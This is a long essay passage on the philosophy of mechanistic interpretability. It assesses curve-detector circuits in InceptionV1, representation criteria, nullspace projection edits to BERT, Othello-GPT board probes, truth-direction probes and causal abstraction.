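An image built to excite a neuron may not be typical of what excites it in practice, so the researchers also examined natural photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. His labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", and they matched the activations well. Strong activations were rare, and most of the curves in the dataset seemed to produce weak activations or none. When the researchers weighted each activation by how much it added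 to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. In some of the mismatched images, a further visualisation revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the researchers suggested that the neuron detects curves better than people do. That may be right, but it counts some of the mismatches as support for the hypothesis, which makes the hand-labelled images a weaker test of it.

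Many of the photographs that activated neuron 379 most were of clocks, so the neuron might detect a few kinds of round object rather than curves in general. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves. The drawings raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset, and filling or colouring the shapes made little difference. Kästner and Crook take this to rule out the rival hypothesis. The inference is sound, because a clock detector would not be expected to respond so strongly to a bare arc. Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation by drawing angles and gradually rounding them. The strongest response rose as the corner became a curve.

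To learn how the neurons do this, the researchers traced the connections back to the input. The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and the neurons in 3b combine lines and early curves into curves. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the later neuron responds when the earlier one finds a short piece of curve at each point of that arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and inhibit the later neuron. The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, so a description of one applies to all of them.

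Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Olah and colleagues call this a "cleanroom reimplementation", meaning one written from an understanding of how the circuit works. The team showed both networks the same drawn curves and reported in *Curve Circuits* (2021) that the hand-set neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

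### Could the replica have failed?

Kästner and Crook consider the replica a severe enough test to justify confidence in the team's account of the circuit. They take the idea of a severe test from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. The second condition matters because a false hypothesis can also agree with the data when the test is too easy. For example, if every student passes an exam, a pass is no evidence that a particular student knows the subject.

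How severe a test the replica is depends on the hypothesis being tested. It is a severe test of the claim that the algorithm, as the researchers describe it, is enough to detect curves in a network of this shape, because it could easily have refuted that claim. Most ways of setting 50,000 weights would give neurons with no preference for curves, and Olah and colleagues admit that they do not understand the role of many small weights in InceptionV1's circuit. If those weights had been essential, a replica built without understanding them would have failed. Its success shows that the short description includes everything needed to produce roughly these responses.

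Kästner and Crook need the further claim that InceptionV1 itself detects curves in this way, and similar responses are much weaker evidence for that. Two programs can return the same products although one multiplies by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Likewise, the replica would have resembled InceptionV1 just as closely if InceptionV1 used a different algorithm that gave similar responses to drawn curves. The evidence for the particular algorithm comes mainly from the weights, which the team had read before building the replica. The weights and the replica together make a good case, but the replica alone would not meet Mayo's second condition. Rabiza makes the same inference as Kästner and Crook when he takes the close resemblance to show that the decomposition reflects how the circuit is organised.

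Kästner and Crook also call the responses "highly similar" without saying what degree of mismatch would have counted as failure. The comparison they rely on used drawn curves. The replica lacks the natural neurons' tolerance of colour and texture, which was part of the original claim that these neurons detect curves in general. Two other experiments would test the algorithm more directly. A researcher could build a second replica that uses a rival algorithm and check whether the comparison can tell the two apart. She could also use the algorithm to predict how editing weights in InceptionV1 will change the neurons' responses, then make the edits. Olah and colleagues say circuit claims are falsifiable because they allow this kind of prediction.

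A replica also cannot reveal parts that its builders never found. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in the orientations that the ten neurons covered, partly filled by neurons that respond to two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a later search of the same layers with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. The search found curve detectors in addition to the ten neurons. These do not correspond to single neurons, and some of them fill the gaps.

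### Freiesleben's demand for a functional role

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben is more sceptical. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he rejects the idea that networks store human concepts in individual neurons. He argues that for part of a model to represent a concept, it must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's contribution to the prediction.

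Freiesleben argues that feature visualisation cannot show that a part meets the second condition. For a given neuron, it may produce a picture that looks like cat heads, but it does not test whether the classifier gets worse at recognising cats without that neuron. He also doubts that it settles the first condition, because the pictures change with the starting image and the random seed, and people who expect to see human concepts in strange pictures tend to find them. Olah and colleagues had already argued that feature visualisation does establish a causal link, because the procedure adds everything in the picture in order to make the neuron fire. They are right about that link, but it runs from the image to the neuron, whereas Freiesleben asks about the link from the neuron to the network's answer.

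He makes a similar case against network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the region of an image that activates a unit with the region that people have labelled as an object, such as an airplane. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, so two regions that together covered 100 squares of a grid would need to share only five. Even the best examples reached only about 0.3, and in the network with the most such units, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

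Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, and counts this as evidence against the claim that they represent airplanes. That inference is hasty if the units can stand in for one another. GPT-2 small has such backups for its name movers, and 37 units that match the same concept may well back each other up too. Freiesleben's low overlap scores are harder to dismiss.

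Kästner and Crook cite Freiesleben's paper with approval. They agree that neither method alone shows what a part does, and they offer the curve circuit as a case where researchers did more. The curve neurons do very well on Freiesleben's first condition. On the second, the best evidence is that neurons in the next layer for circles, spirals and other curved shapes take input from the curve neurons as expected. This shows what the curve neurons contribute one layer later. None of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for the curve detectors involves removing the neurons and checking what happens to the classifier's answers, so they do not meet Freiesleben's demand. Kästner and Crook otherwise disagree with Freiesleben less than it seems, since they do not require functions to sit in single neurons.

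### Scale, missing concepts and decomposability

Kästner and Crook discuss six worries about their proposal, three of which bear directly on causal claims.

The most obvious problem is scale. Rabiza points out that InceptionV1 has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters, so the curve circuit covers about 1% of a small network. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook answer that nobody needs to examine parameters one at a time, because patterns involve many parameters and recur, as the rotated curve detectors do. Researchers can also automate some of the work, and an explanation well above the level of parameters may be enough. Kästner and Crook add that findings may transfer between networks, because systems that perform the same difficult task efficiently should resemble one another.

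The evidence for transfer is weaker than the argument implies. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in several other image classifiers, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Recurrence also helped the curve team in a way that may be specific to images, where an edge can appear at any angle and a network needs a copy of the same detector for each. Even with this advantage, the team spent months on the curve neurons, though they had expected to spend a week. This worries Cammarata and colleagues less, because they understood the basics at first glance and spent the extra months on the details. But the basics came from feature visualisation and example images, the kind of evidence that Freiesleben finds insufficient.

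Critics may also doubt that people have the concepts to describe what a network does. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly invent concepts, and they cite a family of neurons that initially confused the Distill team. These neurons respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as when an object stands before a blurred background, so the researchers named them high-low frequency detectors. The new concept improved the causal-role claim, because the familiar label "boundary detectors" would have led to wrong predictions. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains that the neurons often fire at the edge of an object, but they also fire at a change of detail where there is no edge.

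One success does not show how often invention will work. Freiesleben discusses an image of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after researchers add noise too faint for people to see. He takes such cases as a sign that networks rely partly on patterns people do not use, and speculates that these far outnumber the useful patterns people do use. Sometimes the choice of a neuron's label is also a judgement call. In the layer after 3b, one neuron looked like an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling extra responses, until Cammarata and colleagues noticed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

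The remaining worry is that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another detects only cars, but the next layer spreads that information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be neurons, that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers must try to decompose a given network to find out how far it can be done. Rabiza supports them by citing an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to re-express 512 neurons of a small language model as more than 4,000 features. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

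This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but if any distributed pattern can count as a part, then failing to find parts never shows that there are none, since the researchers may have missed them. Rabiza takes more seriously the possibility that decomposition will fail. He thinks large networks often resemble systems in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others, and that researchers may at best be able to explain small, local mechanisms, as in neuroscience. Where decomposition fails, he recommends other kinds of explanation, such as those that network scientists draw from the overall pattern of connections.

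Kästner and Crook think interpretability has better prospects than neuroscience because researchers know every weight in a network and can perform any experiment on it with complete precision. But Jonas and Kording had similar access to their simulated processor, and removing each transistor in turn taught them little about how it works. Their result supports Kästner and Crook's view that how an inquiry is organised matters more than access or any one method.

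### Is a network the kind of thing that has a mechanism?

Rabiza describes the curve circuit much as Kästner and Crook do, but raises an objection they do not discuss. Some mechanists hold that a full explanation must describe every physical part that carries out the process. A trained network, however, is an abstract specification. The chips that run it multiply large tables of numbers, and no piece of hardware corresponds to a particular curve neuron. On this strict view, the circuit describes a calculation rather than a mechanism.

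Rabiza answers that a description can leave out physical details and still constrain them, because any machine that runs the network must have enough distinguishable states to do the calculation. Craver and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini call such descriptions mechanism sketches. Rabiza also argues that computing systems have functional parts even when people define them purely mathematically. For example, a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a tape that stores symbols and a device that reads and writes them, and their interaction explains what the machine computes.

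The objection does little to weaken interpretability researchers' causal claims. Woodward's account applies to a patched activation regardless of which chip does the arithmetic. Physical details matter for questions about hardware, such as Rabiza's example of how fast a large language model runs on a smartphone. By the strict mechanists' standard, the curve circuit is an incomplete explanation, but its causal claims are no less well supported.

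### From one circuit to safety

Kästner and Crook want mechanistic interpretability to do more than explain how a network detects curves. They argue that experts who know how a system's parts work together can make it safer, because they can predict its behaviour in new situations and intervene precisely. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, so they consider such knowledge a necessary complement to testing. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems properly understand their capacities and limitations and be able to intervene.

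The curve circuit supports only the beginning of this argument. Someone who knows the algorithm can predict how the neurons in 3b will respond to a new curve, but not which label the network will give the photograph, because most of the network's layers come later and the explanation does not cover them. Even predictions about the neurons would sometimes be wrong. Cammarata and colleagues tested thousands of slightly different drawn curves and found that barely perceptible changes in orientation or bend could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Kästner and Crook's account of the case includes no intervention that changes the classifier's answers in a desired way. They cite other studies as evidence of control, and whether successful control would also confirm an explanation is a separate question.

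Kästner and Crook's better example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with the texts found with them online. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and suggests that other labels will cause similar ones. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine the same weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

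The case shows that knowledge of a model's internals can reveal a type of failure. But the researchers only needed to know a fact about some of CLIP's neurons, not how the whole model works, so the example gives little support to the claim that safety requires holistic explanation. Safety also depends on what a system will not do. An airport needs to know that no other trick will fool the scanner, and finding one mechanism cannot show that. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues could not fully rule out rare cases in which the neurons fire for something else.

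Kästner and Crook describe the Distill work as a proof of principle and concede that nobody will be able to predict all the effects of a model in society. They still suggest that it may be reasonable to require some degree of mechanistic explanation before anyone adopts a consequential system. Such explanations take a long time to produce, which they see as an advantage because the delay would give political institutions time to react.

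## When does an experiment show that a network uses information it contains?

Freiesleben would accept that part of a network represents a concept only if the part responds to the concept and changing the part changes the network's answer accordingly. Millière and Buckner apply a similar standard to language models. They argue that benchmarks and probes, the most common ways of studying these models, do not test the second condition because neither changes anything inside the network. They favour experiments that edit specific information in the activations and check whether the output changes as it should.

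### Answer keys and ponds

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Millière and Buckner point out that a high score may reflect memory, since a large model's training text covers much of the internet and may include the test. Networks can memorize the labels of millions of examples even when researchers assigned those labels at random, leaving no rule to discover. Millière and Buckner do not think that memory explains everything language models do, but we cannot tell from a score alone which process produced it.

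Behaviour can still be good evidence if the researcher chooses it well. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for patterns of errors and odd cases that would point to one particular algorithm. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" into their prompts.

Millière and Buckner illustrate the limits of probes with an analogy. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with a powerful enough decoder might work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond does not represent the word. Similarly, a successful probe shows that a researcher can recover a property from the activations, but not whether the network uses that property.

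Nothing in a pond depends on the information in its ripples, whereas the later layers of a network take the earlier activations as input, and training has adjusted them to use that input well. Information in a trained network is therefore more likely to be used than information in a pond. But an experiment still has to show that it is used in a given case, because a probe's accuracy cannot show this.

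### Harding's three criteria

Millière and Buckner take their standard for such experiments from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Her *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests researchers can run. Her motivating example concerns BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Suppose that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, the researcher needs to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for this.

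| Criterion | What must hold | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property. | Train a probe and test it on new inputs. |
| Use | The network uses that information to perform the task. | Reduce the information, leave everything else alone, and see whether performance worsens in the expected way. |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about an input. | Take an input that the network handles badly, set the property to its true value, and see whether the output improves. |

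A probe can put a number on the information. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows h. A probe's average prediction error, measured as its cross-entropy loss, cannot fall below the remaining uncertainty. Therefore

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

For a property with two equally common values, such as singular and plural, the entropy H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that predicts the property with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it, but not that the network uses that information.

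The test for use depends on whether the model's predictions change "in the expected way". Harding gives the example of a model that has to continue "The man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing information about number leaves the model at 50% for each, this is evidence that it used that information. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its predictions may be worse, but this is no evidence that it used information about number.

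Real experiments can only approximate the test for use, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways they might read it, and requires an edit to reduce the information that every plausible probe can extract. Second, the same activations also carry information about other properties, so the edit should leave the predictions of probes for those properties roughly unchanged. Harding treats the quality of the evidence as a matter of degree, and how good it must be depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

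Misrepresentation needs its own criterion because a state may be unable to carry false information. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On that account, smoke cannot carry false information about fire. Harding wants representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes, and a failure like the "waltzes" example requires activations that are about grammatical category but wrong about it. Activations that carry no information about grammatical category would not count as misrepresenting it.

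*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's verdicts always concern a particular task, which makes them less general and less explanatory. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. The objection about generality has some force for anyone asking what a network represents overall. But the restriction is useful for interpretability experiments, since the studies of circuits have shown how much a result depends on the task and the comparison.

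Harding's tests also reveal an assumption in activation patching. When a researcher replaces an activation from the Germany run with one from the France run, she assumes that the new activation represents France correctly and represents everything else as the old one did. This is plausible for a prompt about capitals, but it is least plausible for inputs that the network handles badly, which are the ones that matter for misrepresentation.

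### Projecting a property away

A more direct approach is to find where a model's activations carry a property and remove it. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced one such method, iterative nullspace projection, to remove protected attributes such as gender. Applied to grammatical number, it works as follows.

1. Record the activations at one layer for many words, and label each word singular or plural.
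2. Train a linear probe to predict the label. With two labels, the probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and its prediction depends on how far an activation extends along that direction.
3. Subtract from every activation its component along the direction. The probe now gives the same answer for every word. The activations for which this holds form the probe's nullspace.
4. Train a new probe on the altered activations. It can often still predict the label better than chance, because several directions may each capture part of the property. Subtract its direction as well.
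5. Repeat until new probes find nothing more, then let the network continue from the altered activations. If its performance falls, infer that it was using the property.

In step 3, if w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, the new activation is

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

If an activation is x = (3, 1) and the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), the component along w is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6w gives x′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), whose component along w is zero, so the property is erased. Subtracting 5.2w instead gives (−0.12, −3.16), whose component is −2.6. This reverses the property, so a researcher can also use the method to make a singular word look plural.

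Harding regards the method as a useful approximation of her test for use, with two weaknesses. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and *Null It Out* showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards. It may also remove too much. Her test requires only that the information decrease, while projection removes everything the probe can detect and disturbs any other property whose direction overlaps with the one removed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) gives some evidence of this side effect in word representations, where a single well-chosen projection removed gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the relations between other words less. A drop in performance after many rounds may therefore be partly due to the loss of other information.

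### Relative clauses in BERT

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used the reversing version to test whether BERT follows a rule of English grammar. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". A reader who thought the blank was still inside the relative clause "the officers love" might match it to "officers" and choose "are".

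The researchers trained probes to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one, and treated eight of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations as the part that carries this information. They put every verb in the training sentences in the past tense so that the probes would not pick up singular and plural forms by accident. They also included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where the same word is inside a relative clause in one sentence and outside in the other.

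They then edited the activation at the blank, one layer at a time. One edit pushed it towards "inside the clause", which is false, and the other pushed it further towards "outside", which is true. If BERT uses clause boundaries as the grammar requires, the false edit should make the wrong verb more probable and the true edit should make it less probable. Neither edit should matter when the two nouns have the same number, or when there is no relative clause.

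Millière and Buckner say this predicted pattern confirms that BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb. The results fit the pattern only partly. In the middle layers, the false edit raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points. The true edit lowered it by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that there was little room for improvement because the probability of error was already only 8%. When they looked only at sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the true edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

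That follow-up is also the closest these studies come to Harding's test for misrepresentation. When BERT got a sentence wrong, the researchers set the property to its true value, and the answer improved. The evidence would be stronger if they had compared this change with other disturbances on the same sentences, since almost any disturbance might help on sentences chosen because BERT got them wrong.

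The rest of the experiment gives firmer support to the claim that BERT uses this information. The edits made no significant difference to sentences where clause boundaries should not matter. Edits in randomly chosen sets of eight dimensions produced very small changes that did not match the predictions, so disturbing the network alone does not explain the effect. Edits based on one type of relative clause also worked, though less strongly, on sentences with other types, which suggests that BERT marks clauses in a partly general way.

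The experiment also found that probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer of BERT, but editing that information had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12. A researcher who relied on probes would have concluded that all twelve layers use clause boundaries. The layers where editing failed may still use them, however. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that their edits are linear and BERT is not, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one.

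### The Othello board

Researchers can check only indirectly what a network has learned about grammar. Checking is easier with a board game, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the position and the legal moves exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

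Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. Each game was only a list of the squares where players had placed their discs, without the rules or the board. The moves were legal but random, so there was no strategy to learn. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. This copy had an error rate of 0.02% on games it could not have memorised.

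They next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying at least 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, had error rates as low as 1.7%. On a network with random weights, both kinds of probe had error rates of 25% to 29%, which is still better than guessing. That untrained network is similar to Millière and Buckner's pond, because it preserves traces of the moves it was given but does nothing sensible with them.

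To find out whether the trained network used its information about the board, Li and colleagues edited the network. To change a white disc to black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at several successive layers, because the later layers would otherwise restore the original board from activations that the edit had not reached. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If N moves were legal on the edited board, the researchers counted the mismatches between those moves and the network's top N predictions. Measured against the edited board, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

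They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorization does not easily explain this result, since no game in the training data could have reached those positions.

### Own pieces or black pieces?

Li and colleagues concluded that the network has a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each square held a disc of the player about to move, held an opponent's disc, or was empty. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for the best linear probe trained to predict black, white or empty.

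The table shows how the two descriptions are related.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Working out the colour requires knowing both the owner and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot combine the two in the way needed, because it only adds up separate contributions, but a nonlinear probe can. The probes of Li and colleagues therefore succeeded by computing the colour from information that the network holds in a simpler form.

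Nanda and colleagues then repeated the editing test with a single addition in place of the repeated small adjustments. To change a disc from the opponent's to the player's own, they added the "own" direction for that square to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{own}}$$

Here p is the direction from the linear probe and α sets the size of the push. The average number of errors fell to 0.10, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. Removing a disc by pushing towards "empty" left 0.02 errors. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

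The first description had thus passed a fairly demanding causal test before a better one replaced it. The table shows why the test did not reveal the mistake. Each edit changed one disc at one moment in a game. When Black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning an opponent's disc into one's own, and it makes the same moves legal, so every edit that Li and colleagues made fits both descriptions. To separate them, a researcher has to apply one fixed direction on both players' turns. If the network keeps track of ownership, that direction should produce a black disc on Black's turn and a white one on White's. The success of a single "own" direction fits the ownership description.

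Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to those of Li and colleagues without contradicting them. Their results do support the main claim, that the network uses information about the board to choose its moves, but they refute the claim that the encoding is essentially nonlinear. A successful edit showed that the network uses something from which the colours can be worked out. The researchers supplied "black" and "white" themselves, because people describe a board that way.

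Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and suggest that the question may not always have one answer. A network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects might have a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity that Newton's law uses. In Othello, ownership suits the task better than colour, since whether a move is legal depends on whose discs surround whose, whatever their colours.

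Further studies help show how general the result is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe finds the board even in a single-layer Othello network. According to Millière and Buckner, the same study found that deeper networks use the board to choose their moves but shallow ones do not. Since both kinds of network do the same task and contain the same decodable information, only intervention distinguishes them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy by an unsupervised method and found that the models had learned similar features of it. They consider this much stronger evidence than before that such models learn the board. Both decoding results make it less likely that the board is peculiar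 to one network or one probe, but they bear only on Harding's information criterion. The evidence that networks use the board still comes from the edits.

These results don't test misrepresentation in Harding's sense, because the researchers created the false boards themselves. Othello-GPT almost never makes mistakes on random games, but a version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. A researcher could check whether the board encoded in its activations was wrong in those cases, and whether correcting it made the predicted moves legal.

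Millière and Buckner are cautious about extending the Othello findings to models of ordinary language. The best case they discuss is a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas of models trained on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers took a model's activations for a story in which someone drains one beaker, and replaced the part describing a second beaker with activations from a story in which someone drains that second beaker. The combined activations matched no text the model had processed. After the edit, the model's continuations were more often, though not always, consistent with both beakers being empty. The same edit did nothing useful in a network with random weights, so the edit alone does not explain the result.

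### Directions for truth

The most disputed case concerns truth. Several groups have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, partly hoping to detect when a model's output contradicts information inside it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann retested two of these methods, one from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and the other from Collin Burns and colleagues. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, a probe that had learned to recognise true statements could fail on their negations, although the output of a probe that tracks truth should reverse when a statement is negated. Such a probe may have learned another property that correlated with truth in the training examples.

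Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that these methods would be unlikely to find a model's beliefs even if it had some. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right, be coherent in its verdicts on a statement and its negation, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. The last requirement is close to Harding's use criterion. The others go beyond what she requires, because belief is more than representing one property in one task.

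In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to distinguish true from false statements, using simple, unambiguous examples. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others. When Marks and Tegmark edited activations along the direction their probes had found, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. They obtained one direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. It generalised about as well as the directions from other kinds of probe, but editing along it had more effect on the output. Probes can therefore be similarly accurate even when the model uses the information they detect to different degrees, as in the layers of BERT.

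This largely answers the objection that truth probes only pick up correlations. It does not yet establish that a model has beliefs, because a direction that governs how the model labels short factual statements might play no part when it gives advice or writes a story. The transfer between subjects is evidence of uniformity only within a narrow class of sentences. Building a lie detector raises a further problem, since Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether current models have the states that lying requires.

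### From use to mechanism

Millière and Buckner acknowledge that interventions usually require full access to a model's weights, which companies often withhold from academics and regulators. Many of the methods also need a lot of computing power. Anthropic's researchers noted that a systematic search for features in Claude with sparse autoencoders would take more computing power than training the model did. Millière and Buckner also expect the methods to create new problems, including illusions that arise from spurious features.

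They also say clearly that tests such as nullspace projection, which can show that a property matters to the output, are not enough to understand a network in the way that programmers understand a program. For that understanding they turn to circuits, and expect researchers to test candidate components and then combine the results into an account of the whole.

They do not argue for that final combination. Interventions may show that one part of a network uses one piece of information and that another part uses the next, without showing that the first part passes it to the second or what calculation comes between. Millière and Buckner suggest using causal abstraction to measure how well a proposed algorithm matches a network, but they do not say how close the match must be to explain anything.

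The edits to Othello-GPT show that the network uses the board, but they show almost nothing about how it computes the board from a list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could explain the steps for empty squares. Each move names a square, and a square with a disc on it never becomes empty again, so a square is empty if nobody has played there. They compared what the first layer's heads write when a move occurs with the direction for "empty" at that square, and found that the two were almost opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. A probe could tell empty squares from full ones 76.8% of the time before those heads and 98.9% of the time after them. This is evidence about parts, their activity and their order. Nanda and colleagues have no comparable account of how the network computes which discs flip, although they found a direction that marks the discs that have just flipped.

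The edits also don't show that the board is the network's only route to a legal move. In the second half of a game, the correct moves were often available at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still worked there, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several circuits, including simpler ones for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. They also suggest that early layers may make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

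## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same causal test?

Millière and Buckner suggest using causal abstraction to measure how well an algorithm matches a network. It tests a whole explanation rather than one part at a time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) as a common language for patching, ablation, circuit analysis and most of the field's other methods. Passing the test shows that an algorithm is the one the network runs only if rival algorithms would fail, and in several experiments rivals passed too.

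### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, two triangles followed by a triangle and a square give "false", because only the first pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches (P) and whether the right pair matches (Q), then outputs "true" if P and Q have the same value.

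To claim that a network implements this algorithm, a researcher proposes an alignment. It assigns a separate group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables and gives a rule for translating each group's activations into its variable's values, here "yes" and "no". The alignment leaves out all other neurons.

She then tests the alignment with interchange interventions, in which she patches the network and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. Suppose the base input is the one above, with P = yes and Q = no, and the source input is a square and a triangle followed by two triangles, with P = no and Q = yes. If she gives the algorithm the source's P but keeps the base's Q, both are "no", and the answer changes from "false" to "true". In the network, she copies the activations of P's neurons from the source run into the base run and checks whether the answer also becomes "true".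 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps on which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{swaps tried}}$$

The table shows this for the same base input and four kinds of source. Its last three columns give the network's answer under three assumptions about what the patched neurons carry.

| Source input | Algorithm's answer | Neurons carry P | Neurons carry the final answer | Neurons carry nothing relevant |
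|---|---|---|---|---|
| P yes, Q yes | false | false | true | false |
| P yes, Q no | false | false | false | false |
| P no, Q yes | true | true | false | false |
| P no, Q no | true | true | true | false |
| **Accuracy** | | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A wrong alignment gets half the swaps right by luck, so only a score well above 0.5 is evidence for an alignment. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of one network by hand to follow the algorithm, and confirmed with code that the network agreed with the algorithm on every swap among the 81 possible inputs.

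A network that learns the puzzle itself is harder to align with the algorithm, because its weights don't indicate the algorithm and no group of neurons need correspond to P. Geiger and colleagues found the algorithm in a trained network using a method called distributed alignment search. It rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. But researchers then use the same measure of agreement as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how freely the search can choose its alignment.

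### A patch that works through the wrong units

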